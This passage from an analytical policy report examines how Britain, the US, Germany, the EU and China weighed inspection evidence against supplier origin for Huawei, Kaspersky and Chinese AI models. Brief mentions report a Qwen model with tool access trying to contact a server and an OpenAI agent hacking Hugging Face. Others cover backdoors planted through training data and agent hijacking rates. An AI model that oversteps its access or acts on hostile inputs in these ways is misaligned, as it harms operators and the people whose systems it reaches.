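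In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology anywhere in the world. The NCSC concluded that this undermined the British arrangement. HCSEC belonged to a Huawei subsidiary on the Entity List, so the new rules could stop Huawei from sending it equipment, designs and binaries. Huawei would also have to redesign its products around other companies' chips, or help create new chips without American tools. The NCSC thought it would be "extremely challenging", and perhaps impossible, to gain confidence in the results.

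On 14 July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of the year and, by the end of 2027, to remove what they already had. No new test result prompted the decision. HCSEC's earlier findings had some influence, because Huawei's record gave the NCSC little confidence that the company could redesign complicated products safely. But the Board said it had no input into the decision, and its next annual report did not appear until September.

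The stated reason explains the ban on new equipment better than the removal of existing equipment. The NCSC acknowledged that the May sanctions did not affect support for existing equipment, some of which HCSEC had already inspected. But it feared that later American measures might, which was a reason to reduce dependence on Huawei. Huawei also fixed the problem with HCSEC's ownership in November 2020 by transferring the centre to a new company that was not on the Entity List. The inspections continued, but the government kept the ban.

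*The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, an article in a trade publication, called the explanation plausible but said it made the earlier policy look flimsy. The policy was fragile because Britain had accepted a risk on condition that it could inspect the equipment, and the United States was able to make inspection impractical. American distrust of Huawei therefore changed British policy, even though the British inspectors' findings stayed the same.

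The United States went further and paid for removal. Congress set aside $1.9 billion in 2020 to help small carriers replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, then authorised about $3 billion more in December 2024 because the original sum was too small. The House Homeland Security Committee now cites the $5 billion total as a warning about Chinese AI. Carriers qualified based on who had made their equipment, whether or not anyone had found a fault in it.

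In July 2024 Germany's interior ministry announced an agreement with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 the operators must also replace the two companies' management software in the access and transport networks, though much of the hardware there can stay. The ministry said this was needed to reduce dependence and protect critical infrastructure, but it published no inspection that found sabotage. What the operators had to remove depended on who supplied it and how important that part of the network was.

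In 2020 the European Union issued voluntary guidance asking member countries to assess suppliers' risks and restrict high-risk ones, but many governments were slow to act. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would require mobile operators to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment within 36 months of the EU listing those suppliers. The proposal names no company or country, but it treats links to a country of concern as a reason to exclude a supplier, and a good product test would not by itself take a supplier off the list.

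### Did inspection work?

The NCSC argued that finding so many defects showed the system was working properly. That argument is strong if the system's purpose was to make British networks safer. Operators learned of flaws they would probably have missed, and Huawei repaired many of them. The Board could give even limited assurance only because HCSEC's work had made the defects "fairly well understood".

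The inspectors also helped with a problem that took years to correct. Many of Huawei's circuit boards used an old operating system whose maker was about to end normal support. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019. They dealt with another 35% during 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25%. Without inspection, British operators might have discovered the problem only after an attack.

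But inspection did not settle whether Britain could trust Huawei. HCSEC could have found a deliberate backdoor, which would surely have affected the government's decision, but it could not have found equally strong evidence in Huawei's favour. Even if it had read all the source code and matched every binary to it, a well-disguised flaw, a rigged build tool or a harmful update the following year would still have been possible.

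The inspectors also had to assess products that kept changing. The NCSC said that one good build would give it no confidence in a product's long-term security, because it needed to see better engineering across many products and versions. The inspections produced detailed findings about the quality of the equipment, but they revealed very little about Beijing's intentions and could not show what the Chinese government might order Huawei to do later.

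### What carries over to AI models

The matching problem is much easier with open-weight models. An evaluator and a buyer can each calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one number in the file does. If the fingerprints match, the buyer has the weights the evaluator tested. A company that retrains or compresses the model creates a different file, and the original evaluation may not apply to it, just as an inspection of one operator's base station did not cover another's. Outsiders can't compare fingerprints for a model the developer hosts, because they never see the file.

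Sanctions hinder testing of open-weight models less than testing of telecom equipment. HCSEC needed Huawei to send it equipment and designs, so American export rules could interfere with its work. Z.ai is also on the Entity List, as the House committees' chairmen note, but CAISI could still test GLM-5.3 because the company had published the weights. Evaluators can also keep running a downloaded model offline after relations with its developer break down.

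Model weights are harder to inspect than source code, however. HCSEC's engineers could search a program for an unsafe function and work out what an attacker might do with it. Nobody can yet read a large model's weights that way, so evaluators must rely mainly on running the model. An exact match between two files proves that the buyer has the tested model, but not that the test found everything in it.

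The training data and the program that trains the model are closer to source code. Inspectors might find examples in them written to plant a backdoor, or see how censored material got into the model. But few developers publish everything they used, and inspectors would face a harder version of Huawei's matching problem. Repeating a large model's training can cost millions of dollars, and small differences in the order of calculations can produce different weights. A developer could show inspectors clean data and release a model trained on something else, and the inspectors would have no cheap way to detect the switch.

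HCSEC's access to Huawei's working methods would also be hard to reproduce. At a technical session after a Board meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, the NCSC had Huawei's engineers search their live development database for OpenSSL, chosen as an example. They found an unmanageable number of permitted versions, including some with known flaws. The NCSC learned about the company's methods as well as one product, and predicted that equipment it had not yet examined would probably have similar problems. Someone who downloads an AI model gets no comparable view of how its developer works, and has to test the next model when it comes out.

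Repairs also work differently for open-weight models. The NCSC could require Huawei to fix a flaw and ask HCSEC to check the result. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but each user decides whether to install it.

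## Kaspersky: what source-code access and audits settled

Kaspersky, an antivirus company based in Moscow, voluntarily offered much of the openness that Britain got from Huawei by agreement. Starting in 2017, it moved customers' data to Switzerland, let governments read its source code and hired outside auditors. The United States banned its products anyway, and Germany advised people to replace them. Neither government has published evidence of a backdoor in the software.

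### Why antivirus software is hard to inspect

An antivirus program needs to read almost every file on a computer, because malware can hide in any of them. It therefore runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it has access to the whole machine. It can also send suspicious files to its maker for analysis. The maker sends frequent updates, which contain signatures (descriptions of new malware) and sometimes new program code. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI (2022), describes the program's connection to its maker as permanent, encrypted and impossible to check.

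A hostile maker could turn each of these functions against the customer. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024), Kaspersky could switch its software overnight from searching for malware to collecting sensitive information. Even an honest maker can receive a customer's secrets. In 2017 Kaspersky said that its software had copied an archive of secret American hacking tools from a home computer in 2014, because it had correctly recognised the tools as malware, and that the company had then deleted the archive.

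Updates are the main obstacle to inspection. If a maker sends out ten updates a day and an inspector needs a month to examine the program, customers will have received about 300 updates by the time the inspector reports. Checking every update before release would prevent this but delay protection against new malware. An inspector who saw only the general release would still miss an update that the maker sent to a single customer.

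### The American ban and the courts

In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered most federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. CISA's *BOD 17-01* gave them 30 days to find the software, 60 to plan its removal and 90 to begin removing it. The order did not cover Kaspersky's training courses and threat reports, or its code inside other companies' products. The law allowed DHS to act on a "known or reasonably suspected" threat (Department of Homeland Security, 2017), so DHS did not have to prove that anyone had misused the software.

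A DHS official gave Congress three reasons for the order, as summarised by Judge Tatel (2018) in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence agencies compel the company to help, and antivirus software has broad access to the computers it protects. DHS saw a danger whether the Russian government was "acting on its own or in collaboration with Kaspersky", according to SlashGear's *DHS Bans Kaspersky On Federal PCs Over Russia Fears*. The company's good faith was therefore almost irrelevant, because an honest company might still have to obey a Russian government order, or might not notice that spies had broken into its systems.

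Congress passed a broader ban on federal use in November 2017, and the president signed it in December. Kaspersky sued over both measures. In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab (2018) pointed out that DHS officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach a government system. It argued that the law was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. Department of Homeland Security*, Judge Kollar-Kotelly (2018) dismissed both cases in May 2018, and an appeals court upheld her decision in November.

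Tatel wrote for the appeals court that the ban was "prophylactic, not punitive" and that Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences". Kaspersky had suggested milder rules, such as letting agencies use its products if it stopped operating in Russia, but the court thought this would only replace one burden with another. Kaspersky also complained that Congress had singled it out when many other security companies did business in Russia, and the court replied that Kaspersky was the company the experts had warned about.

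The rulings are little evidence about the software itself. The judges dismissed the cases early, when they still had to accept Kaspersky's factual claims as true, and the constitutional question was whether Congress had a legitimate purpose, not whether its suspicions were correct. The courts also never weighed the evidence behind the DHS order, because they dismissed that challenge on the ground that overturning the order would have left the broader law in place.

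### What Kaspersky opened to outsiders

Kaspersky announced its Global Transparency Initiative in October 2017, a month after the DHS order. The initiative's main parts were the move to Switzerland, centres where outsiders could review source code, and regular audits.

Kaspersky said in 2020 that it had finished moving the processing of threat data from Europe, North America and some Asia-Pacific countries to Switzerland, according to WinFuture's *Probleme mit Kaspersky-Diensten nach Drohnenangriffen in Russland* (2026). The move made it harder for Russian police to seize the servers or for spies to tap the data on Russian networks, but it did not stop an employee in Moscow from reaching the data remotely.

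Outsiders also don't know how much Kaspersky still relies on Russia. In October 2026 its customer portal, password manager and other services failed worldwide around the time Ukrainian drones hit data centres of the Russian company Yandex. Kaspersky blamed technical problems and said its antivirus protection was still working. Nobody has confirmed a connection, but WinFuture could not establish whether Kaspersky's systems still needed Russian data centres.

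Kaspersky opened its first review centre in Zurich in 2018 and later opened others in several countries. Governments and business customers could read the source code of its main products there, examine past updates, and rebuild the software to check that it matched the released version. A careful reviewer might find a crude backdoor this way, and that risk would discourage the company from planting one. But British inspectors had struggled for years with Huawei's code, so a reviewer on a short visit could easily miss a flaw disguised as a mistake. Reviewers also could not check updates that Kaspersky had not yet written.

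Audits were better suited to that problem. In letters from January 2026 in *Kaspersky-Warnung*, Michels, who runs Kaspersky's public affairs in Europe, describes an audit that ran from August 2024 to July 2025. It followed SOC 2, a standard for checking a company's internal controls over a period of time, and examined how Kaspersky developed and released its antivirus updates. Michels says the auditors found the process secure against tampering. Such controls can stop a rogue employee from tampering with an update. They offer less protection against an order from the company's management, who can authorise a release or change the controls.

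A second audit, under the ISO 27001 standard, covered how Kaspersky transfers and stores suspicious files in data centres in Frankfurt, Zurich, Toronto and Schlieren. It could show that the company had a sound system for protecting those files, but it could not rule out that someone with permission to open them would pass them to Russian intelligence.

Michels also cites a study for the Tyrol chamber of commerce in Austria, which compared antivirus companies on 60 measures of transparency and accountability. Kaspersky matched or beat the industry benchmark on 57 of them, more than any other company in the study. That it lost trust despite this record suggests that openness was not enough.

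### The 2024 prohibition

In 2018 Tatel had stressed that the federal ban left every other customer free to buy Kaspersky's products. In June 2024 the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky from making new sales of antivirus or security software to Americans from 20 July, and from sending updates to existing customers from 29 September. Shortly before the second deadline, Kaspersky replaced its software on many American customers' computers with another company's antivirus program. The replacement showed how much a software maker can change remotely, and some customers complained that they had not agreed to it.

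The US Department of Commerce wrote that the question was whether Russia could use Kaspersky's software to harm the United States, so better protection for the company's customers would not necessarily improve national security. The department did not claim in its decision that the software worked badly. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service.

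Kaspersky said it had offered to let an independent reviewer check its updates, detection rules and the data it received. The published decision does not mention such an offer and describes the company's proposals only in general terms, as changes to American staffing and operations and various technical measures. The Department's detailed reply is in an appendix, which the Department kept confidential because the appendix contains business information.

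Its published objections still show where outside verification would have helped and where it would not:

- Kaspersky's managers could change its data policies whenever they liked. A reviewer with the power to block changes could have dealt with much of this.
- Engineers could write a vulnerability into the source code. A reviewer might find it, but could not promise to.
- The company could hold back new signatures from chosen customers, leaving them exposed to a particular attack. A reviewer who checked only what Kaspersky sent would miss this, though one who compared deliveries to different customers might notice.
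- Kaspersky's staff could tell Russian hackers which computers ran vulnerable software. This would leave no trace in the program at all.

The Department rejected the technical proposals partly because none was "completely effective". No antivirus company in any country could meet that standard, since any of them could hide a flaw or misuse what it knows about its customers. The Department applied the standard to Kaspersky because of the Russian government's power over the company and record of cyberattacks. It therefore based how much remaining risk it would accept on the company's nationality, which an audit could not change.

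But the Department exempted Kaspersky's threat reports, training and consulting from the ban where these were purely informational. Customers can read a report from Moscow without giving its author access to their computers.

### Germany's warning

The BSI issued its warning on 15 March 2022, three weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It recommended replacing Kaspersky's antivirus software but did not ban it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the agency had no proof of a concrete threat from the products. The agency worried that Russian authorities might force Kaspersky to take part in an attack, or attack customers through the company without its consent.

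German law then allowed the BSI to warn about security flaws in products if it had "sufficient indications" of danger. Kaspersky argued that the agency had identified no flaw. The Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia defined a flaw more broadly. It reasoned that antivirus software has such far-reaching access that only trust in its maker makes it safe to use, so a loss of that trust is itself a security flaw. B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI* reports that the court found sufficient indications of danger in Russia's conduct and its threats against Germany.

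The court also held that the warning was neither arbitrary nor politically motivated, according to BornCity's *OLG court ruling*. But BornCity's *Some insights about the warning of German BSI against Kaspersky antivirus software* says politics clearly played at least some part. Kaspersky then went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which refused the case in June 2022 because the company had not exhausted its other legal options, according to B2B Cyber Security. These were all urgent proceedings, in which judges examine the evidence only briefly. heise online's *Kaspersky* reports that nearly four years later the company had still not brought a full case.

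Kaspersky has tried to get the warning withdrawn under a new law. Since December 2025, the BSI has had to remove a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient indications of danger. Michels argues that none remain, because no known incident with the software since 2022 has confirmed the agency's fears. The lack of known incidents is only weak evidence of safety. If Russia had a 5% chance each year of using the software in a visible attack, the chance of four years without one would still be about 81%. Secret theft of files might never be discovered.

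Michels also quotes minutes of a December 2025 BSI meeting at which a senior official argued that withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason. Michels says the department responsible for the warning had proposed removing it. If the quotation is fair, the agency kept the warning partly out of concern for its reputation, although the same official also said that the facts had not changed. The BSI told heise online that it was keeping the warning because the reasons for it still applied.

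By June 2026 Kaspersky was lobbying to restrict such warnings to flaws that a patch can fix, according to the Lobbyregister's *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2026). The BSI would then have to identify a specific fault in the software and could no longer warn about a maker it considered unreliable.

### Chinese reviews of American products

China has acted against American suppliers on similar grounds but with much less explanation. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. The agency said the products had relatively serious security problems but did not describe them. Unlike antivirus software, a memory chip does not send files to its maker or receive daily updates, so the danger is less obvious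 and an explanation would have been more useful.

In January 2026 Chinese authorities reportedly told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms React to China’s Reported Software Ban* lists CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks among those firms. The Star's *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US and Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026) cites three unnamed people as its sources for the order. An earlier version of the story in The Jerusalem Post says the authorities feared the software could send confidential information abroad. It also says nobody knew how many companies had received the notice.

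On 6 August the Cyberspace Administration opened a formal review of Palo Alto Networks. The announcement, in Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026), cites national security and critical infrastructure but no suspected fault. If the January reports are right, some Chinese companies had been ordered to drop the software seven months earlier, which suggests the review did not decide the matter. *China launches review of Palo Alto Networks* (Hess, 2026) also notes growing tension at the time between the two countries over technology supply chains and AI.

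### How much evidence each government published

| Decision | Published reasoning | Published evidence of a fault or misuse |
|---|---|---|
| US directive on Kaspersky, 2017 | Access, Russian law and officials' ties | No conclusive evidence of a breach, by Kaspersky's account of officials' testimony |
| German warning on Kaspersky, 2022 | Access, an uncheckable connection and Russian pressure | None |
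| US ban on Kaspersky, 2024 | Detailed, with a confidential appendix | None |
| Chinese finding on Micron, 2023 | Brief | Claimed serious problems but described none |
| Chinese instruction on security software, 2026 | No public announcement | None |
| Chinese review of Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | Brief | None when the review opened |

The American and German governments published much more reasoning about Kaspersky than China did about Micron, but hardly more evidence of wrongdoing. The reasoning is still valuable because it shows outsiders which steps depend on facts and which on judgment, and they can't examine the Micron finding that way. For example, a reader can accept that Kaspersky had access to the whole computer and had to obey the FSB, yet doubt that this justified a ban on sales to ordinary households.

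China could have published a similar argument about American security software. CrowdStrike's programs also run deep in the operating system and update themselves, and the company is subject to American surveillance law. The arguments about access and legal power would be about as strong as those against Kaspersky, except that independent courts offer protection in the United States.

### Which AI products resemble antivirus software

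An AI agent hosted by its developer has much in common with antivirus software. It may read a customer's email and files and run commands on the customer's computer, and it sends what it reads to the developer's servers. The developer can change the model at any time, so an evaluation done in July may not apply to the product in October. The customer might not notice a change that affected only one account.

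Commerce worried that Kaspersky could withhold updates, and the developer of a hosted model can similarly give certain customers worse answers without telling them. American agencies recommended doing this in September 2026 as a defence against distillation, which shows that they consider it practical.

Downloaded model weights differ from antivirus software because the developer can't update them. A model with access to tools may still try to contact a server, as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did. But the customer can block the connection without making the model useless, whereas an antivirus program without updates soon fails to recognise new malware.

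Many products combine fixed and changing parts. A hospital might run downloaded Chinese weights inside an American agent program that updates itself every week. The weights would stay as the evaluator tested them, but the program, like Kaspersky's software, could change after testing. A buyer who checked only the model's origin would overlook the program.

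## Whether test results or origin drive decisions

The American and German governments acted against Kaspersky without publishing evidence of a fault in its software. Several governments did much the same with DeepSeek, restricting it months before CAISI published its first evaluation of a Chinese model. Many companies, by contrast, kept adopting Chinese models after the warnings, largely because the models were cheap. Experiments on other topics suggest that people weigh both test results and origin, but no published experiment seems to have tested this with an AI safety report.

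### Experiments on who made a proposal

Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger proposed the idea in 1988. In an early experiment, Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for drastic cuts to both superpowers' nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Reagan, 90% of people thought it was even-handed or favoured the United States, compared with 80% when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Most of the gap therefore came from distrust of Gorbachev (36 points) rather than loyalty to Reagan (10 points).

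*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) found the same effect in an ongoing conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. A third study examined whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on who they think wrote it. Readers of a safety report could similarly take a word like "mixed" as damning or reassuring depending on whose model it describes.

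It can be sensible to rate a plan lower because it comes from an opponent. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that a person who is unsure what a proposal is worth can learn something from who supports it. If an enemy likes the plan, it may well favour the enemy. This reasoning is weaker for a test result, because others can check it by repeating the test.

### Vaccine experiments

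Studies of COVID-19 vaccines are closer to the case of AI because respondents saw a test result and the maker's country together. The researchers described imaginary vaccines, varied each feature at random, and measured how much each feature changed people's choices.

Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated With US Adults’ Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, surveyed 1,971 American adults. Respondents were 13 percentage points less likely to choose a vaccine if it came from China rather than the United States, and 4 points less likely if it came from Britain. Raising efficacy from 50% to 70% added 7 points, and raising it from 50% to 90% added 16. If these effects simply add up, a Chinese vaccine with 90% efficacy would be about 4 points less likely to be chosen than an American one with 70%.

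Kreps and colleagues also varied who recommended the vaccine. A recommendation from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention added 9 points compared with one from President Trump, and one from the World Health Organization added 6. A trusted endorser helped, but not enough to offset the effect of Chinese origin. Daziano (2022), in *A choice experiment assessment of stated early response to COVID-19 vaccines*, also varied the country of origin and the health agency that backed the vaccine. The choices of 2,723 Americans showed a strong aversion to Chinese vaccines.

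Europeans reacted in a similar way. In *Which vaccine attributes foster vaccine uptake?*, Stöckli, Spälti and colleagues (2022) asked 5,432 people in France, Germany and Sweden to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they would be to take various vaccines. The average was 4.64 for Chinese vaccines and 5.52 for German ones. It was 4.68 for vaccines with 55% effectiveness and 5.57 for those with 95%. Switching from China to Germany made about as much difference as 40 percentage points of effectiveness, although the paper's abstract lists origin among the smaller effects.

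Origin influenced even people who paid attention to effectiveness. Strong supporters of vaccination responded more to effectiveness than people who were hesitant about vaccines in general, yet they were 26% more willing to take a German vaccine than a Chinese one, compared with 7% for the hesitant group. Not everyone cares about origin, though. According to a review, *Confidence and Receptivity for COVID-19 Vaccines*, 64% of Chinese respondents in one survey had no preference between domestic and foreign vaccines.

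A vaccine is like a downloaded model in that its maker can't alter it after delivery. But these experiments measured average preferences, so they can't show why people avoided the Chinese vaccines. Some respondents may have doubted the efficacy figure, which would mean they discounted a test result. Others may have believed it and disliked the vaccine anyway. The choices were also hypothetical, and people might choose differently when offered a real vaccine.

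### Language models that know the author's nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment, but with AI models instead of people. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from Mistral) each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 sensitive topics, for a total of 4,800. The same models then rated how far they agreed with every statement under ten conditions, producing 192,000 ratings. In one condition they saw no author. In the others they were told that the statement came from a person, from someone from China, France or the United States, or from an AI model.

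When no author was named, the models' average agreement was mostly above 90%. All four models agreed less when the supposed author was "a person from China". DeepSeek, the only Chinese model of the four, had the largest overall drop, about 6 points. On international politics, DeepSeek's ratings fell by 24 points and Grok 2's by 14, while o3-mini's fell by less than 3 and Mistral's change was not statistically significant.

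Germani and Spitale think the models judged whether an opinion fitted the author's nationality. Individual ratings suggest this explanation rather than ordinary distrust of Chinese people. DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was Chinese, because it expected a Chinese author to support Beijing's position. Grok 2 similarly rated its agreement with a call for universal public healthcare at 95% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from the USA". On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors.

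The raters were older AI models judging opinions on social and political topics, so the study is weak evidence of how a ministry would read a safety report. It is more relevant to how evaluators produce one, because they often use an AI model to grade answers, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek's code. In the study, telling the raters that an unnamed AI model had written the text changed average scores by less than a point, but Grok 2 marked down political statements attributed to DeepSeek. Evaluators can easily avoid this risk by removing model names before grading.

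### Surveys of trust in AI

Surveys about AI itself suggest that people separate ability from trust. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, respondents in 11 of those countries saw China as the leader in AI, but trust in its models lagged. A benchmark result showing that a Chinese model is highly capable may therefore do little to make people trust it.

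People who already use AI seem more relaxed about Chinese models. In *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, Jiang reports on a survey of more than 1,000 users by the consultancy Artificial Analysis. It found that 71% of American respondents and 87% of those in the EU were willing to adopt Chinese models, but more than half would do so only on infrastructure outside China. This condition makes sense if they worry more about the Chinese government getting their data than about a slant or a backdoor in the weights.

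National identity affects trust in China too. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* describes research that linked Chinese users' trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT to how they saw their nation. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026), another study of people in China who use the two products, asked whether DeepSeek was accurate in actual use and whether friends and colleagues thought it credible. These questions measure DeepSeek's reputation, so the answers can't show whether a test result would change anyone's mind.

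### An experiment with a safety report

Researchers could find out fairly easily whether test results or origin drive decisions. They could recruit people who approve software purchases in the United States, China and a third country such as Brazil, and give each person a one-page report on a model that would power an AI agent. The report would name an American or Chinese developer, an American or Chinese evaluator, and a hijacking rate of 2% or 20%. The price, the form of release and the place where the model runs would be the same in every report.

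Each person would say whether they would let the agent read their company's email and what hijacking rate they would expect if another laboratory repeated the test. If the reported rate is 2%, someone who expects 15% is discounting the finding, while someone who expects 2% but still refuses the Chinese model accepts the finding and distrusts the supplier.

A study would need about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of the developer's country on approval, if roughly half of the people approve. Testing whether people discount results because of the developer's country takes a larger sample. If a good result raised approval by 30 points for an American model and 20 for a Chinese one, the study would need about 3,100 people to have the same chance of detecting that difference.

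### Restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and governments began to restrict the company's products within days.

| Authority | Date in 2025 | Restriction | Published test cited | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy | January | Told personnel not to use it | None | Security and the model's origin |
| Italy's data protection authority | 30 January | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | None | Handling of personal data |
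| Taiwan's digital ministry | 31 January | Barred it from government bodies and critical infrastructure | None | Data transfer and Chinese origin |
| Texas | 31 January | Barred it from state devices | None | Data collection and Chinese influence |
| Australia's home affairs department | 4 February | Removed it from government systems | None, though officials had an unpublished risk analysis | Data collection and a foreign government's power |
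| South Korea's privacy regulator | 15 February | Suspended new downloads of the app | None | Handling of personal data |
| US Commerce Department | March | Barred it from the department's devices | None | Security of the department's systems |

CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025, at least six months after every decision in the table. Security companies had begun to publish jailbreak results for R1 by the end of January, but no authority gave the model's measured behaviour as the main reason for its restrictions.

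Most of the orders concerned DeepSeek's app and online service. A jailbreak test can't show who reads the messages that users send to a server in China. Regulators learn that from the company's answers, its contracts and its network traffic.

Origin also mattered more in some cases than in others. Italy's regulator had blocked ChatGPT, an American product, for about a month in 2023, also over personal data. South Korea allowed new downloads of DeepSeek again in April 2025 after the company changed its privacy terms, although it was still Chinese. Both regulators responded to conduct that a company could correct. Taiwan's ministry described DeepSeek as a Chinese product when it explained its decision, and no change to the product could have removed that objection.

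American politicians have used test results since then, but to support positions they already held. When the House chairmen opened their investigation in April 2026, they cited federal tests that found the leading Chinese models repeated Party narratives far more than American ones did, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They also wrote to Airbnb that companies adopting Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". The tests measured what the models wrote about politics, which doesn't show whom the architecture was designed to serve. CAISI's results on hijacking would have been more relevant to Airbnb, which uses a Chinese model for customer service, but the published excerpts from the letters don't mention them.

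### The European Union's tests

Two EU bodies have begun testing Chinese AI models without first announcing a restriction. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reported on 9 October that officials had confirmed the work to Politico. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing "a couple" of Chinese models. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, was studying Chinese models alongside leading American and European ones to assess their capabilities, limitations and risks.

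The JRC runs the Chinese models on its own secure computers and did not ask their developers for special access or licences. This protects its data and keeps the developers from influencing the test. American models took longer to obtain. Anthropic announced its Mythos model's hacking abilities in April 2026, and by September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after a process that began in the spring, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

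The JRC's tests include models from three regions, which could help to separate origin from performance. But a European Commission official told Politico that safety and security were not the tests' main focus, and the Commission has no plans to use the Chinese models in its daily work. No purchase or ban therefore seems to depend on the results yet. ENISA and the JRC are building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where sectors such as energy, finance and health can try AI tools on mock networks. The Commission wants a separate EU evaluation capacity to start work in 2027 and help its AI Office to regulate.

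European buyers need test results because they can't rely on a model's nationality to predict how it behaves. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) asked models offered by European companies about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan, and collected more than 4,400 answers. Mistral Medium, a French model, denied that there were camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but never in French or English. American models denied it in 2 of 138 answers. Z.ai's GLM, which Mistral also offers, gave propaganda or refused to answer in 64% of cases in Chinese and 47% in English.

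This is one writer's test, and it counts refusals together with propaganda. It still gives some outside support to CAISI's finding that Chinese models repeat Party positions, especially in Chinese. The French result also shows that a buyer who excluded Chinese developers and did no testing could still get a model that denies the camps.

### What companies did

Companies that chose Chinese models mostly talk about cost and speed. Airbnb said publicly that it relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", a phrase the House chairmen quoted back to the company with alarm. Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a Moonshot AI model. In October 2026 a large German technology company dropped Mistral for Chinese open models, according to Politico reporting cited by Stanciuc.

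Using a Chinese model can save a lot of money. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, compared Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Both scored 47 on an index of ability, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. A company that used ten billion tokens a year would pay about $12,000 for Kimi and $48,000 for GPT-5.2. If each successful hijacking cost the company $500, Kimi would have to be hijacked about 72 more times a year than GPT-5.2 to cancel out the saving.

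Usage of Chinese models has grown quickly, though the figures measure different things:

- The House chairmen cited reports that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from about 1% in late 2024 to 30% at the end of 2025.
- CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites a Swedish-funded study that counted more than 9.5 million downloads of Qwen models from October to November 2025.
- Luong found more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face by March 2026.
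- In July 2026, Lingua Sinica reported that Chinese open-weight models held four of the top five places on the weekly leaderboard of OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many different models.

None of these figures measures how many businesses depend on a Chinese model. One engineer can download a model ten times, and many derived models have hardly any users. CEPA's source counted only about 2,800 models based on Qwen, so the count of derived models depends heavily on what a researcher includes. OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to compare and switch models, and they probably care more about price than a bank or a hospital does.

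The Qwen downloads came in the two months after CAISI's warning about DeepSeek, so the warning did not stop people from downloading Chinese models. But it concerned another company's products, and downloads might have grown faster without it.

Companies can also run their own tests, so a company that ignores CAISI's results may still have evidence of its own. For example, a company that wants a model to summarise complaints can test the model's accuracy on its own data. It is less likely to test for hijacking, which takes more skill, so a government's results could help it most there.

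### Kimi K3 and OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. These two events allow a rough comparison of how people react to Chinese and American AI.

Washington's reaction to Kimi K3 focused on China and its AI industry. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported on 23 July that President Trump was threatening to block American access to Chinese AI models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying". CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of the model's hacking ability the same day. Bessent had given his warning earlier that week, so the assessment can't have prompted it. The threats also covered Chinese models in general, while the assessment covered only Kimi K3.

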